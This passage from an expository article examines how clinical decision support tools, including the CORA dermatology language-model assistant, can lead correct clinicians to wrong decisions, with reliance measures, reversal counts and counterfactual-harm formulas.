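# When clinical decision support overrules a clinician who was right

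## Clinical decision support and the error of overruling a correct clinician

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient, such as an alert, a reading of an image or an answer to a clinical question. Hospitals install it largely to catch mistakes, and it does, but it also makes mistakes of its own. Sometimes a patient's care follows the software's wrong answer even though the clinician had the right one.

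A harmful reversal is a change from a correct human judgement to an incorrect final decision after machine advice. A beneficial reversal is a change from an incorrect human judgement to a correct final decision. Both can come from the same habit of following advice, so a count of one means little without a count of the other. The definitions are easy to apply when a dermatologist has a biopsy result. They are harder to apply when the clinician never formed a separate view, when experts disagree about the truth, or when the decision did not belong to the clinician.

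### Alerts, image readers, risk scores and language models

The oldest systems follow rules that people wrote in advance. Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, named safe prescribing as one of the areas where such systems have had most effect. When a doctor orders a drug, the software compares the order with the patient's record and shows an alert if the dose is too high or the drug clashes with another. A busy doctor can also take the absence of an alert as approval. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) describes the worst case, in which the software replaces the clinician's own checking instead of adding to it.

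Image-reading programs learn from labelled examples instead of following written rules. *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors* (Wies, Hauser and Brinker, 2024) discusses a program that sorts pictures of pigmented skin lesions into melanoma, a dangerous cancer, and naevi, which are ordinary moles. The program also displays reasons for its classification, a feature called explainable AI.

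Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, built a risk score for people with advanced lung cancer who receive immunotherapy. The model uses routine clinical and blood data, including smoking history and where the cancer has spread, to estimate whether treatment will control the disease and how long the patient will live. Twenty physicians each made forecasts for ten patients, first without the model's output and then with it.

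Language-model assistants answer in ordinary prose rather than choosing from a fixed list, so it is often harder to tell whether their advice was right than whether a mole was diagnosed correctly. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) studied how the format of a language model's explanation affects the accuracy of physicians' diagnoses. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on infectious disease consultation, describes how a doctor could follow a model's advice and start antiretroviral drugs too early in a patient with HIV and a cryptococcal infection, which is fungal.

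### What counts as right

To judge whether the clinician or the system was right, researchers need a reference standard, which is the evidence they take as the truth about a case. For a mole, this is usually a pathologist's examination of the tissue, and for the lung cancer forecasts it was what later happened to the patient.

*Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*, a meta-analysis from March 2026, put dermatologists' pooled sensitivity for melanoma (the share of melanomas they correctly flag) at 78.6% and their specificity (the share of harmless lesions they correctly clear) at 75.3%. At those rates, they would miss about 21 of every 100 melanomas and raise a false alarm over about 25 of every 100 harmless lesions.

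A harmful reversal can reduce either sensitivity or specificity. A dermatologist who recognises a melanoma but accepts the program's "benign" misses a cancer, while one who recognises a harmless mole but accepts "melanoma" sends the patient for unnecessary surgery. A simple tally gives these errors the same weight, though hardly any patient would. Dermatologists seem to consider this asymmetry. Challen and colleagues note that they "err on the side of caution" with doubtful pigmented lesions, which lowers their measured accuracy but makes patients safer. A program that makes them less cautious may therefore score well on beneficial reversals while increasing the most important risk, that of missing a melanoma.

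### The eight possible outcomes

The clinician's first judgement, the machine's advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Wies and colleagues set out all eight using data from a reader study, an experiment in which clinicians judge stored cases, often with and without machine advice.

| First human judgement | Machine advice | Final decision | Plain description | Conflict-and-confirmation name |
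|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Everyone agrees and is right | True confirmation, correct |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Clinician abandons a shared right answer | True confirmation error |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Clinician keeps the right answer | False conflict, correct |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | **Harmful reversal** | False conflict error |
| Wrong | Right | Right | **Beneficial reversal** | True conflict, correct |
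| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Clinician rejects a correction | True conflict error |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Clinician escapes a shared mistake | False confirmation, correct |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The mistake stands | False confirmation error |

In the last column, "true" and "false" indicate whether the machine's answer was right, and "conflict" and "confirmation" indicate whether it disagreed or agreed with the clinician. A false conflict is therefore a wrong machine answer that contradicts a correct clinician.

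Rikard Rosenbacke, who studies how doctors work with AI, named three of the errors: the true conflict error, the false conflict error and the false confirmation error. *False conflict and false confirmation errors are crucial components of AI accuracy* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and Stuckler, 2024) applies these names to the melanoma study. *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration* (Rosenbacke, 2025) explains that they came from labelling each quadrant of a two-by-two grid by Jussupow and colleagues. Wies and colleagues answered that three errors give an incomplete picture, and added the true confirmation error and the four combinations that end well.

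Rosenbacke defines the false conflict error in two ways in his thesis. In one part, it means that an incorrect AI persuades a correct clinician to switch. In another, it means only that the physician is correct and the AI is incorrect, whatever the physician then does. The second definition counts a case as an error even if the doctor ignores the bad advice, so only the first matches a harmful reversal.

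False confirmation is a wrong machine answer that agrees with a clinician who is already wrong. The clinician's answer stays the same, but the patient loses the chance that the clinician would have kept doubting it. Rosenbacke and his co-authors raise this problem against Kempt and Nagel's proposal that no further steps are necessary when an AI second opinion agrees with the doctor. Under that rule, nobody would look again at the cases in which both were wrong.

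Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same, but wrong answers to an open question can differ, which the table does not show. If a doctor suspects pneumonia, a language model suggests heart failure, and the patient has a clot in the lung, both are wrong and they disagree. A doctor who switches to heart failure is counted in the bottom row, even though the model's suggestion did not confirm the doctor's diagnosis.

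Researchers use several other vocabularies for the same eight rows. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found three of them. The oldest puts every acceptance of wrong advice under "over-reliance", which lumps harmful reversals together with false confirmations. A newer one, from 2023, looks only at the cases in which the clinician and the machine disagreed, and it supplies two useful measures:

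- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the clinician was first right and the machine wrong, the share in which the clinician kept the right answer.
- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the clinician was first wrong and the machine right, the share in which the clinician adopted the right answer.

If relative self-reliance is 60%, 40% of the cases in which bad advice contradicted a right clinician ended in a harmful reversal. The number of such cases depends on how accurate the clinician and the machine are. Suppose a clinician is right about a yes-or-no question in 80 cases out of 100, the machine is right in 90, and their mistakes are independent. The machine will then contradict a right clinician in 8 cases (0.8 × 0.1) and a wrong clinician in 18 (0.2 × 0.9), and both will be wrong in 2. A clinician who always followed the machine would have 8 harmful reversals and 18 beneficial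 ones, for a net gain of 10, the difference between the machine's 90 correct answers and the clinician's 80. Regulators and hospitals have to weigh such gains and losses in a benefit-risk assessment, the documented judgement of whether a medical product's expected benefits outweigh the risks that remain after controls.

Rosenbacke uses the same multiplication to estimate how often false confirmation occurs, and he states that it assumes independent errors. The estimate is probably too low, because a lesion that is hard for a dermatologist to judge may well be hard for a program too. In the counts from Wies and colleagues, the clinician's first judgement and the program's advice were both wrong in 150 cases, while multiplication would predict about 100.

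The melanoma data also show why a harmful reversal is defined as one that happens "after machine advice", not "because of" it. Roughly 1,500 judgements included 64 harmful reversals and 199 beneficial ones. But in 58 other cases, the clinician and the program were both right and the clinician then changed to a wrong diagnosis. Wies and colleagues suggest that unrealistic explanations might have caused this. A simpler possibility is that the clinicians were inconsistent, since they read each lesion again at least two weeks later and people do not always give the same answer twice. If so, some of the 64 harmful reversals may also be ordinary inconsistency unrelated to the program.

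### Automation bias is a tendency, not an outcome

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without checking it against other evidence. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, researchers first described it in aviation and only later in clinical decision support. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which distinguishes errors of commission from errors of omission. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* applies this distinction to clinicians, who make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and an error of omission when they fail to act because the software gave no prompt.

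Writers often use "automation bias" as if it meant the harmful reversal itself. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*, for instance, describes how the bias can lead clinicians to reverse their own correct decisions, and cites a study in which this happened in 6% of cases. The description is fair, but the 6% measures how often reversals occurred, not how strongly clinicians were inclined to trust the machine.

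Automation bias and harmful reversals can each occur without the other. A doctor who accepts every alert without reading it shows a strong automation bias, but on a day when all the alerts are right, this harms no patient. Another doctor might carefully check the advice, find the argument for it plausible, and give up a correct diagnosis for reasons that most colleagues would have respected.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formally separates reliance, which it defines as the probability that a person follows the machine's recommendation, from the ability to tell one situation from another. A person can lose accuracy by following too often or too seldom, or by following at the right overall rate but accepting advice in the wrong cases. Telling clinicians to be more sceptical addresses only the rate. It might reduce harmful reversals, but if clinicians cannot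 tell which advice is bad, they will lose beneficial reversals as well.

### Persuasion, compliance and workflow

Most experiments study persuasion, in which the clinician comes to believe the wrong answer and so no longer disagrees with the system. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a 2021 pilot study, general practitioners assessed skin lesions and then saw fictitious AI advice. When the advice was wrong, correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points and the doctors' confidence went up.

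In compliance, the clinician still thinks the machine is wrong but does what it recommends, because a protocol requires it or because refusing looks too risky. For example, a nurse may be sure that a sepsis alert is mistaken but work in a hospital where she must draw blood after every such alert. Raees and Papangelis mention in passing that a person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. An interviewer who asked the nurse for her opinion before and after the alert would hear the same answer both times and record no reversal. The definition covers her case only because it compares a human *judgement* with a final *decision*.

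The last route is a workflow that makes the decision without the clinician. In 2019, Challen and colleagues expected that future systems might triage patients by themselves or screen referrals to decide who gets access to a service. A milder form can occur in cancer screening, where many programmes send disagreements between two readers to arbitration, a further human review that decides whether to call the person back. If one of the readers is software, a radiologist can be right about a scan, hold to that view, and still be overruled because the arbiter agrees with the software.

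In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) object to the usual arrangement in which an AI advises and a human accepts or rejects the advice. They write that people frequently ignore good advice and rely too much on bad advice, and that their skills may decline over time. They argue for combining human and machine judgements that were made independently. This prevents the machine from persuading the clinician, who commits to an answer without seeing the machine's. But harmful reversals can still happen, because a clinician's correct answer is overruled whenever the combining rule favours the machine's wrong one.

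All three vocabularies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed assume that the human receives advice and makes the final decision. Experiments built on that assumption measure little besides persuasion, so their reversal rates cannot be applied to a hospital where staff must follow protocols or software sorts the queue.

### Hard cases

An electrocardiograph often prints its own interpretation on the same sheet as the heart tracing, so the doctor sees both together. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a wrong automated diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, and some patients received needless drugs as a result. Nobody can say how many of those were harmful reversals, because nobody recorded what the doctors would have concluded from the tracing alone. Raees and Papangelis make the same point about experiments that show advice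 from the start, since a switch can't be observed without a first judgement.

Strictly speaking, such a case is therefore not a harmful reversal, but the patient may still be worse off. The right term for this is counterfactual harm, which is judged by comparing what happens to a person with what would have happened to the same person without the system. Researchers can estimate it for a group by giving similar doctors the tracing alone and comparing error rates. This produces a net figure and cannot identify which doctors would have been right on their own.

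Asking doctors for a first judgement solves the measurement problem but may change the behaviour being measured. Rosenbacke found that some doctors clung to their initial diagnosis after committing to it, even when it was wrong. Doctors who have to write down an answer first may well resist bad advice better than doctors in an ordinary clinic, who don't have to.

*The clinician was right by luck.* In the lung cancer study by Prelaj and colleagues, unaided physicians correctly forecast whether treatment would control the disease 57% of the time. Treatment controlled it in 65 of the 100 patients, so a doctor who always answered yes would have scored 65%. Many of the correct first forecasts were probably not much better than guesses. When a doctor guesses right and then defers to a wrong model, the case still belongs in the harmful reversal row because the patient lost a right answer, but it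 does not show that the model overrode expertise. A study with many lucky guesses will contain plenty of harmful reversals even if every doctor in it would do well to defer to the model. Records of how confident the doctors were at the outset would help to distinguish lucky guesses from expert judgment.

The reference standard used to decide who was right can itself be wrong. *Noninvasive genomic detection of melanoma* (2011) reports 13 moles that pathologists had read as benign and a gene test had classed as melanoma. By the reference standard, the test was wrong all 13 times. The pathologists then examined further sections and found an invasive melanoma in one of the moles. Suppose a doctor had first judged that mole harmless and then deferred to the test. That reversal would have counted as harmful before the second examination and beneficial after it. For any yes-or-no question, correcting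 the reference standard changes whether the clinician's first judgment, the system's advice and the final decision each count as right, so a harmful reversal becomes a beneficial one and vice versa.

A second biopsy review can settle a question about a mole, but some diagnoses are harder to check. Challen and colleagues give the example of pneumonia, which is loosely defined and which experts diagnose inconsistently. Rosenbacke points out that the cause of a patient's death sometimes remains unknown. He adds that a grid of right and wrong has no category for "maybe", which is often the honest answer for a patient with several diseases. If competent experts still disagree after seeing all the evidence, a study has no fact on which to classify the case, so it should either exclude the case or report the count under each expert reading.

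A doctor orders three weeks in a rehabilitation unit. The insurer's software predicts that such patients need ten days, and the insurer declines to pay for the rest. The doctor may have been right, in which case the patient goes home too early. For the patient, this could be worse than most misread moles. It is still a coverage decision and not a harmful reversal, because the software advised the insurer, and the insurer decided what it would pay for. The doctor's clinical judgement was not overruled, but the insurer will not fund the care. The distinction is less clear when the insurer calls the care medically unnecessary, since that is a clinical claim and the patient's later course could show it to be false. But the dispute is then about the terms of a policy and rights of appeal, and changing how clinicians receive advice would not change its result.

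## Counting harmful reversals

Wrong advice can overturn a correct answer only where the clinician is right and the machine is wrong, and it does so only if the clinician then gives way. The frequency of such reversals is therefore a product:

frequency of harmful reversals = share of cases in which the clinician is right and the machine wrong × share of those cases in which the clinician gives way

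The second share is one minus relative self-reliance. The first has nothing to do with anyone's psychology. It depends on how hard the cases are and how good the clinician and the machine are at them, so a hospital that switches to more accurate software may see fewer harmful reversals even if its doctors are exactly as deferential as before. (They may also become more deferential, since the new software will so seldom let them down, and that would use up part of the gain.)

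### The CORA study

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) published enough detail in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* to calculate both shares. They tested CORA, a language model assistant that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook before answering a question, then displays the passages it cites. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries, nearly all past their residency, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, the physician first chose an answer alone, then saw CORA's answer and its passages, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed the original choice. The invitation did not mention that CORA would sometimes be wrong, and the physicians received no feedback while answering the questions.

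This produced 736 pairs of answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones, while 498 answers stayed right and 105 stayed wrong. The net gain was 87 answers, or 11.8% of the total. The 23 harmful reversals average one for every two physicians, but 37 physicians scored higher with CORA, eight scored the same and only one scored lower. A hospital that compared only each physician's scores before and after would therefore have seen little sign of the harmful reversals.

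The product also requires knowing when CORA was wrong. In 48 decisions the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. The physician kept the right answer in 31 of them and lost it in 17, so relative self-reliance was 31/48, or 64.6%. In 171 decisions the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right. The physician adopted the right answer in 110 of those, so relative AI reliance was 110/171, or 64.3%. The frequency of harmful reversals is then:

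48/736 × 17/48 = 6.5% × 35.4% = 2.3%

That is 17 decisions out of 736, but the study counted 23 changes from right to wrong, which is 3.1%. Chanda and colleagues do not explain the difference. If their reliance figures cover all 736 decisions, simple subtraction fills in the rest:

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Ended right | Ended wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 | 6 |
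| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 | 17 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 | 61 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 | 44 |
| All | | 736 | 608 | 128 |

The six missing reversals are in the first row. In each, CORA agreed with the physician's right answer, but the physician changed to a wrong one. These count as harmful reversals under the definition, but wrong advice cannot have caused them, and the product leaves them out. Percentages elsewhere in the paper imply that in four of the six, the physician had just rated at least one passage as supporting CORA's answer, which was also the physician's own. A misclick or a change of mind seems a more likely cause than persuasion.

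The six cases still give a rough estimate of how often physicians abandon a right answer unprompted (6 times in 473, or 1.3%). At that rate, unprompted changes would account for less than one of the 17 reversals that followed wrong advice (48 × 1.3% = 0.6). The true number may be higher, since the questions CORA got wrong were probably harder and people may change their answers more often on hard questions.

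In the melanoma data from Wies and colleagues, dermatologists abandoned a right answer in 64 cases where the program contradicted it and in 58 where the program gave the same answer. They waited at least two weeks between readings, whereas CORA's users reconsidered each question within minutes. The studies differ in other ways too, but the longer gap is a plausible reason why the dermatologists' answers drifted more. Researchers who leave such a gap should report how often people abandon a right answer that matches the machine's, or readers will attribute too many reversals to the machine.

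In the last row, where the physician and CORA were both wrong, the final answer was wrong in all 44 cases. The published counts do not show how many of these were false confirmations, in which the physician and CORA had picked the same wrong answer.

Like the dermatologists and the melanoma program, the physicians and CORA tended to be wrong on the same cases. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the physicians were at first wrong in 215. If those errors were independent, both would have been wrong about 27 times, and CORA would have contradicted a right physician about 65 times. In fact, both were wrong 44 times, and CORA contradicted a right physician 48 times. Assuming independence would therefore have overstated the opportunities for harmful reversals by more than a third.

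### How far the 2.3% travels

The figure applies to questions that Chanda and colleagues drew from exam collections, using only the 2,207 out of 4,855 for which CORA's search step classified the evidence it found as sufficient. CORA was right in 87.5% of decisions on the questions in the reader study. With the same underlying model, Llama 4, it was right only 62.2% of the time on open-ended questions that the researchers built from case reports published since January 2025, again counting only questions with sufficient evidence. A doctor is more likely to ask for help with a patient who resembles one of those case reports than with one who resembles a standard exam question. Physicians would also do worse on such cases, so the first share would not simply triple along with CORA's error rate, but it could easily grow.

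A better model has the opposite effect. CORA scored 93.0% on the exam questions and 80.5% on the case reports when it used GPT-5 instead of Llama 4. The researchers chose an open model for the physicians because a hospital can run it on its own computers and keep patients' data on them. They did not test whether physicians defer more readily to a stronger model, so the second share for such a system is unknown.

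The estimate is also subject to sampling error. Chanda and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 51.0% to 78.4% for relative self-reliance, so the share of physicians who give way could be between about 22% and 49%. Multiplying by the observed 6.5% puts harmful reversals after wrong advice at 1.4% to 3.2% of decisions, without counting uncertainty in the 6.5% itself. A more precise estimate would need many decisions. At the rate in this study, it would take more than 3,000 decisions, or about 190 physicians answering 16 questions each, to observe 200 cases in which wrong advice contradicts a physician who was right. Many experimenters avoid needing so many by planting wrong advice, which gives a good estimate of how often people give way but not of how often such disagreements normally occur.

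### What the two reliance measures leave out

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed the two measures that Chanda and colleagues used. They wanted to distinguish people who abandoned a right answer because of wrong advice from people who were wrong from the start, and they think this distinction matters ethically. In their procedure, which comes from research on human advisers, a person decides, receives the advice, and decides again.

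Neither measure includes cases in which the machine confirms the person's first answer. If the person then keeps that answer, an observer can't tell whether they relied on the machine or on their own judgement. If they abandon it, they have relied on neither. Excluding these cases makes sense in a measure of reliance, but it also removes CORA's six extra reversals from the figures and means that neither measure counts false confirmations, however harmful.

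Scores of 100% on both would mean the person accepted every correction and resisted every mistake. Schemmer and colleagues regard this as a theoretical goal, because some machine errors follow no pattern that a human could learn to spot. If all of a machine's errors were like that, and the machine were more accurate than the person, the person would do best to follow it every time. Relative self-reliance would then be zero, and trying to raise it would only lower accuracy.

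The measures also don't show how many people a system affects. In the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 200 people recruited online judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The program was usually 86% accurate, but the experimenters picked reviews so that half of its advice would be wrong. People who saw only the advice kept 71.9% of their right answers when the program contradicted them, which was better than CORA's physicians did. Their accuracy still fell, from 55.5% to 53.9%.

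The rate of harmful reversals is how often wrong advice contradicts a right answer, multiplied by how often people then give way. These people were right 55.5% of the time and the advice was wrong half the time, so if the two were independent, wrong advice contradicted a right answer in about 27.8% of decisions. People gave way in 28.1% of those cases, so harmful reversals would be 7.8% of all decisions. They were wrong and the advice was right in about 22.3% of decisions, and they accepted the correction in 29.6% of those, so beneficial reversals would be 6.6%. The expected net loss is 1.2 percentage points, close to the 1.6 they actually lost. CORA's physicians gave way more readily but had about a third as many harmful reversals after wrong advice, because CORA was rarely wrong when they were right.

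Schemmer and colleagues reserve "appropriate reliance" for a person and machine who together do better than either would alone. CORA's physicians did not meet that standard, because their final answers were right in 82.6% of decisions and CORA's own answers were right in 87.5% of the same decisions. Chanda and colleagues nevertheless place the physicians in the "appropriate-reliance quadrant" of a chart, because both of their reliance scores were fairly high. That placement is accurate, but it does not show whether the physicians added anything to the machine.

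### Citations that seemed to support the answer

Before making a final choice, each physician rated the passages that CORA cited. Chanda and colleagues split the disagreements by whether the physician had judged at least one passage supportive.

| Type of disagreement | At least one passage judged supportive | No passage judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right, CORA wrong: abandoned the right answer | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |
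| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |

The paper emphasizes the top row, which is alarming. Physicians who saw a supportive passage gave up the right answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 for those who saw none. The columns matter too, because physicians who thought a passage supported CORA changed their answer in 77% of cases when they should have and in 65% when they shouldn't have. Once a passage had convinced them, they did little to separate good advice from bad.

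Physicians who found no supportive passage usually kept their own answers. They switched in only 2 of the 25 disagreements where they had been right, but that makes keeping their answers look wiser than it was, because CORA was right in the other 50. The physicians kept 23 right answers and missed 33 corrections. A hospital that told its doctors to ignore any answer without a convincing citation would prevent some harmful reversals but, on these figures, would lose more beneficial ones.

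The counts in the top row are small. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of keeping the right answer runs from 17.2% to 52.6% when a passage seemed supportive and from 79.2% to 100% when none did. The intervals are far apart, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, but its size is very uncertain.

It is harder to tell whether the citations caused the reversals, partly because the physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who already found the answer convincing may have read the passages generously, so a high rating could be a result of persuasion rather than its cause. The instructions, repeated above every rating, told physicians to judge the passages separately from whether they believed the answer, but they may not always have managed to. Physicians often rated the same passage differently. Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive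 and unsupportive citations at random, and no group saw CORA's answers without citations, so they describe their estimates as imprecise and observational. They suggest an experiment that would pair right and wrong answers with passages that support the answer, passages that only share its topic, passages that contradict it, and no passages.

They also argue that when CORA was wrong, no source could truly have supported its answer. That is true only if the answer key was right. The questions came from existing exam collections, and if a current guideline supports a different answer from the key, the key might be out of date. The comparison rests on 23 decisions, so two or three wrong keys would visibly change the result, and they would probably involve answers that looked well supported. An independent dermatologist could check those 23 decisions against current guidelines in an afternoon.

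The researchers hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook so that physicians would judge the text and not its reputation, which may have reduced the effect of citations. In a clinic the names would normally be visible, and physicians might well find a passage from a well-known guideline harder to resist.

### Why a comparison of two groups cannot count reversals

Many trials give the software to one group of clinicians, withhold it from another, and compare their accuracy. Such a trial can show whether the software helps on average, but not how many right answers the software overturned, because no clinician answers the same case both with and without advice.

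Suppose that CORA's two accuracy figures had come from a trial of this kind, with 70.8% of answers right in one group and 82.6% right in the other. Let *h* be the share of cases that clinicians would get right alone but wrong with the software, and *b* the share that they would get wrong alone but right with it. The trial fixes the difference between them:

*b* − *h* = 82.6% − 70.8% = 11.8%

It doesn't fix either one. Every harmful reversal ends in a wrong answer, so *h* cannot be larger than the 17.4% of answers that were wrong with the software. Every harmful reversal also starts from a right answer, so *h* cannot be larger than 70.8%, but the 17.4% is the tighter limit. At the other end, *h* could be zero, because accuracy rose and the rise needs no harmful reversals to explain it. If *p*₀ is the accuracy without the software and *p*₁ the accuracy with it, the general rule is:

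max(0, *p*₀ − *p*₁) ≤ *h* ≤ min(*p*₀, 1 − *p*₁)

So the harmful share could be anything from 0 to 17.4%. At zero, the software corrected 11.8% of answers and spoiled none, and every remaining mistake was one that the clinicians would have made anyway. At 17.4%, the software corrected all 29.2% of the answers that clinicians would have got wrong, and every remaining mistake was new. A trial with separate groups would produce the same two accuracy figures in both cases, and recruiting more clinicians would only make those figures more precise. The paired study found a harmful share of 3.1%, near the bottom of the range.

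In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson give a medical example of the same problem. Half of the patients with a disease die without treatment. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Under either treatment, 80% of patients survive, but the first kills nobody, while the second kills some who would have lived without it. These patients make up 10% of the total, because half would have recovered untreated and the treatment kills a fifth of that half. The rule above correctly gives a range of 0 to 20% for both treatments, so it doesn't help in choosing between them.

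A trial with separate groups can narrow the range for *h* if the researchers also record whether the advice was right in each case. With the counts from the CORA study, the unaided group would have been right in 48 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, and the aided group in 31. Only harmful reversals could have caused this drop of 17, so *h* must be at least 17/736, or 2.3%. Calculating the upper limit separately for cases with right and wrong advice lowers it from 17.4% to 15.6%. The range is still wide, but it no longer includes zero. Trials could publish this breakdown at no extra cost, provided they have a reference standard for each case and record the software's advice.

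In a paired study, committing to a first answer may change how clinicians respond to the advice. Chanda and colleagues add that their design cannot separate the effect of CORA from the effect of thinking again. A group that answered twice without advice would have measured the effect of thinking again directly.

### Counterfactual harm

Counterfactual harm does not depend on a recorded first judgement, so it also covers doctors who see the machine's answer from the start. Richens and colleagues turn the idea into a formula. In simplified notation:

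harm = E[max(0, *U*(default) − *U*(actual))]

*U* measures how well off the person is. *U*(actual) is its value after what really happened, and *U*(default) is what its value would have been under some default action. E is the average over what might have happened under the default, given everything known about the case. The maximum with zero ensures that only losses count, so a gain for one patient can't cancel a loss to another. Benefit has the same formula with the two values of *U* swapped. Richens and colleagues prove that the average improvement over the default equals the expected benefit minus the expected harm.

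The CORA study's arithmetic is the same if *U* is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one, and the default is the physician's first answer, given alone. The benefit is then 14.9% (110/736) and the harm is 3.1% (23/736), and the difference between them is the 11.8-point rise in accuracy.

The choice of default changes the result. For a drug, the default might be a placebo, and for a decision, it might be the usual standard of care. If a hospital normally has a second doctor review difficult scans and replaces that doctor with software, the fair comparison is with two doctors. A study that compares the software with a single unaided doctor will miss the patients whom the software fails but who would have been safe with two doctors.

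### Estimating harm before anyone uses the system

The formula used by Richens and colleagues starts from a decision made with the system and asks what would have happened without it. A hospital would therefore have to put the system into use, and possibly harm people, before it could estimate the harm. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, turn the question around. They start from a decision that an expert made alone and ask whether the same expert would have gone wrong with the system:

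harm = E[max(0, 1[right alone] − 1[right with the system])]

Here 1[...] equals one if the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise. The result can be positive only if the expert was right when working alone, since a wrong answer cannot get worse on this scale.

Their method is for systems that give an expert a shortlist of possible answers and require the expert to choose from it. A threshold controls the length of the list, which can range from only the machine's top answer to every possible answer. When every answer is listed, the expert is effectively working alone. A shorter list makes the right answer easier to find, but the expert cannot choose correctly if the list leaves that answer out.

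Nobody can observe what the same expert would have done with a list they never saw, so estimating it requires an assumption. Straitouri and colleagues offer two, one strong and one weak.

The strong assumption, counterfactual monotonicity, is that an expert who picks the right answer from a long list would also have picked it from any shorter list that contained it. If that holds, a shortlist can do harm only by leaving out the right answer when the expert would have picked it alone. Researchers can count such cases exactly from records of experts working without the system. They take each case that the expert got right and check whether the system's shortlist would have included the right answer. Nobody can test the assumption, because that would require seeing what the same person would pick from two different lists at the same moment. Straitouri and colleagues advise caution about relying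 on it where the stakes are high.

The weak assumption, interventional monotonicity, requires only that experts on average are at least as likely to succeed with the shorter list when it contains the right answer. An experimenter can test this by giving people lists of different lengths. The assumption gives a range for the harm rather than a single figure. The bottom of the range is the same count as before, and the top adds every case that the expert got wrong working alone, even though the right answer was on the list.

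That addition sets an upper limit on harmful reversals, even though an expert who was wrong alone cannot suffer one. A shortlist might distract some experts who would have been right without it, and nobody can observe how many. But their number can't exceed the number of failures with the list. By assumption, those failures are no more common than failures without the list, which researchers can count.

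Suppose an expert working alone gets 77 out of 100 cases right. The shortlist would leave out the right answer in 4 of those 77 and include it in 20 of the 23 the expert got wrong. The harm is 4% under the strong assumption and between 4% and 24% under the weak one. Straitouri and colleagues found that the range was often wide in their own data too.

They then use these estimates to set a limit on harm in advance. A hospital would choose a maximum, say 1% of cases, and the method would look for thresholds that keep the expected harm below it. Under the strong assumption, a threshold passes if the harm it would have caused in *n* past cases satisfies:

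*n*/(*n* + 1) × observed harm + 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ maximum

The second term treats the next, unseen case as if it were certain to be harmful. For a maximum of 1%, the hospital therefore needs at least 99 past cases, even if it has seen no harm in them. The guarantee holds on average across patients and assumes that future patients resemble past ones. Straitouri and colleagues point out that it allows harm to fall more heavily on some groups than on others.

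### More accuracy, more harm

Straitouri and colleagues tested the method on two datasets in which people named the object in a noise-distorted photograph, choosing from 16 categories. The 145 people in one dataset worked alone, and the 2,751 in the other used shortlists. Every threshold that shortened the list caused some harm. When the researchers limited harm to 1%, the thresholds that gave the highest accuracy exceeded that limit, so staying within it meant accepting lower accuracy. The pattern was similar for five image classifiers. The participants were not clinicians, and the method treats every wrong answer as equally bad, whereas clinicians consider some errors worse than others.

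Richens and colleagues fitted a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole to data from randomised trials and found a similar trade-off. Near the dose with the greatest average effect, a slightly higher dose brought little further relief and much more harm. A lower dose could cut the expected harm by 90% while reducing the average effect by only 2%. If decision support behaves the same way, tuning a system for the last fraction of a point of accuracy could cause harm that outweighs the benefit. Neither paper tested this on clinicians.

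The shortlist method also doesn't carry over directly to ordinary advice. CORA's physicians could pick any answer, so the right one was always available to them. The strong assumption doesn't account for advice persuading physicians to abandon a right answer, so under it the method would have predicted no harm. The physicians changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

The method does fit a hospital that requires its staff to follow the machine, because such a rule amounts to a shortlist with one answer. Under that rule, CORA's physicians would have given 644 right answers instead of 608, raising accuracy to 87.5%. They would also have lost all 48 right answers that CORA contradicted. Those are 6.5% of decisions, about twice the 3.1% they lost when they were free to disagree.

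## Why clinicians abandon correct judgements

Most decision support leaves clinicians free to disagree, so a correct judgement is overruled only if the clinician abandons it. CORA's wrong advice led to only 17 such cases, too few to show much about why clinicians do this. Researchers who study the reasons usually create more cases by deliberately adding errors to the advice.

### What planted errors can show

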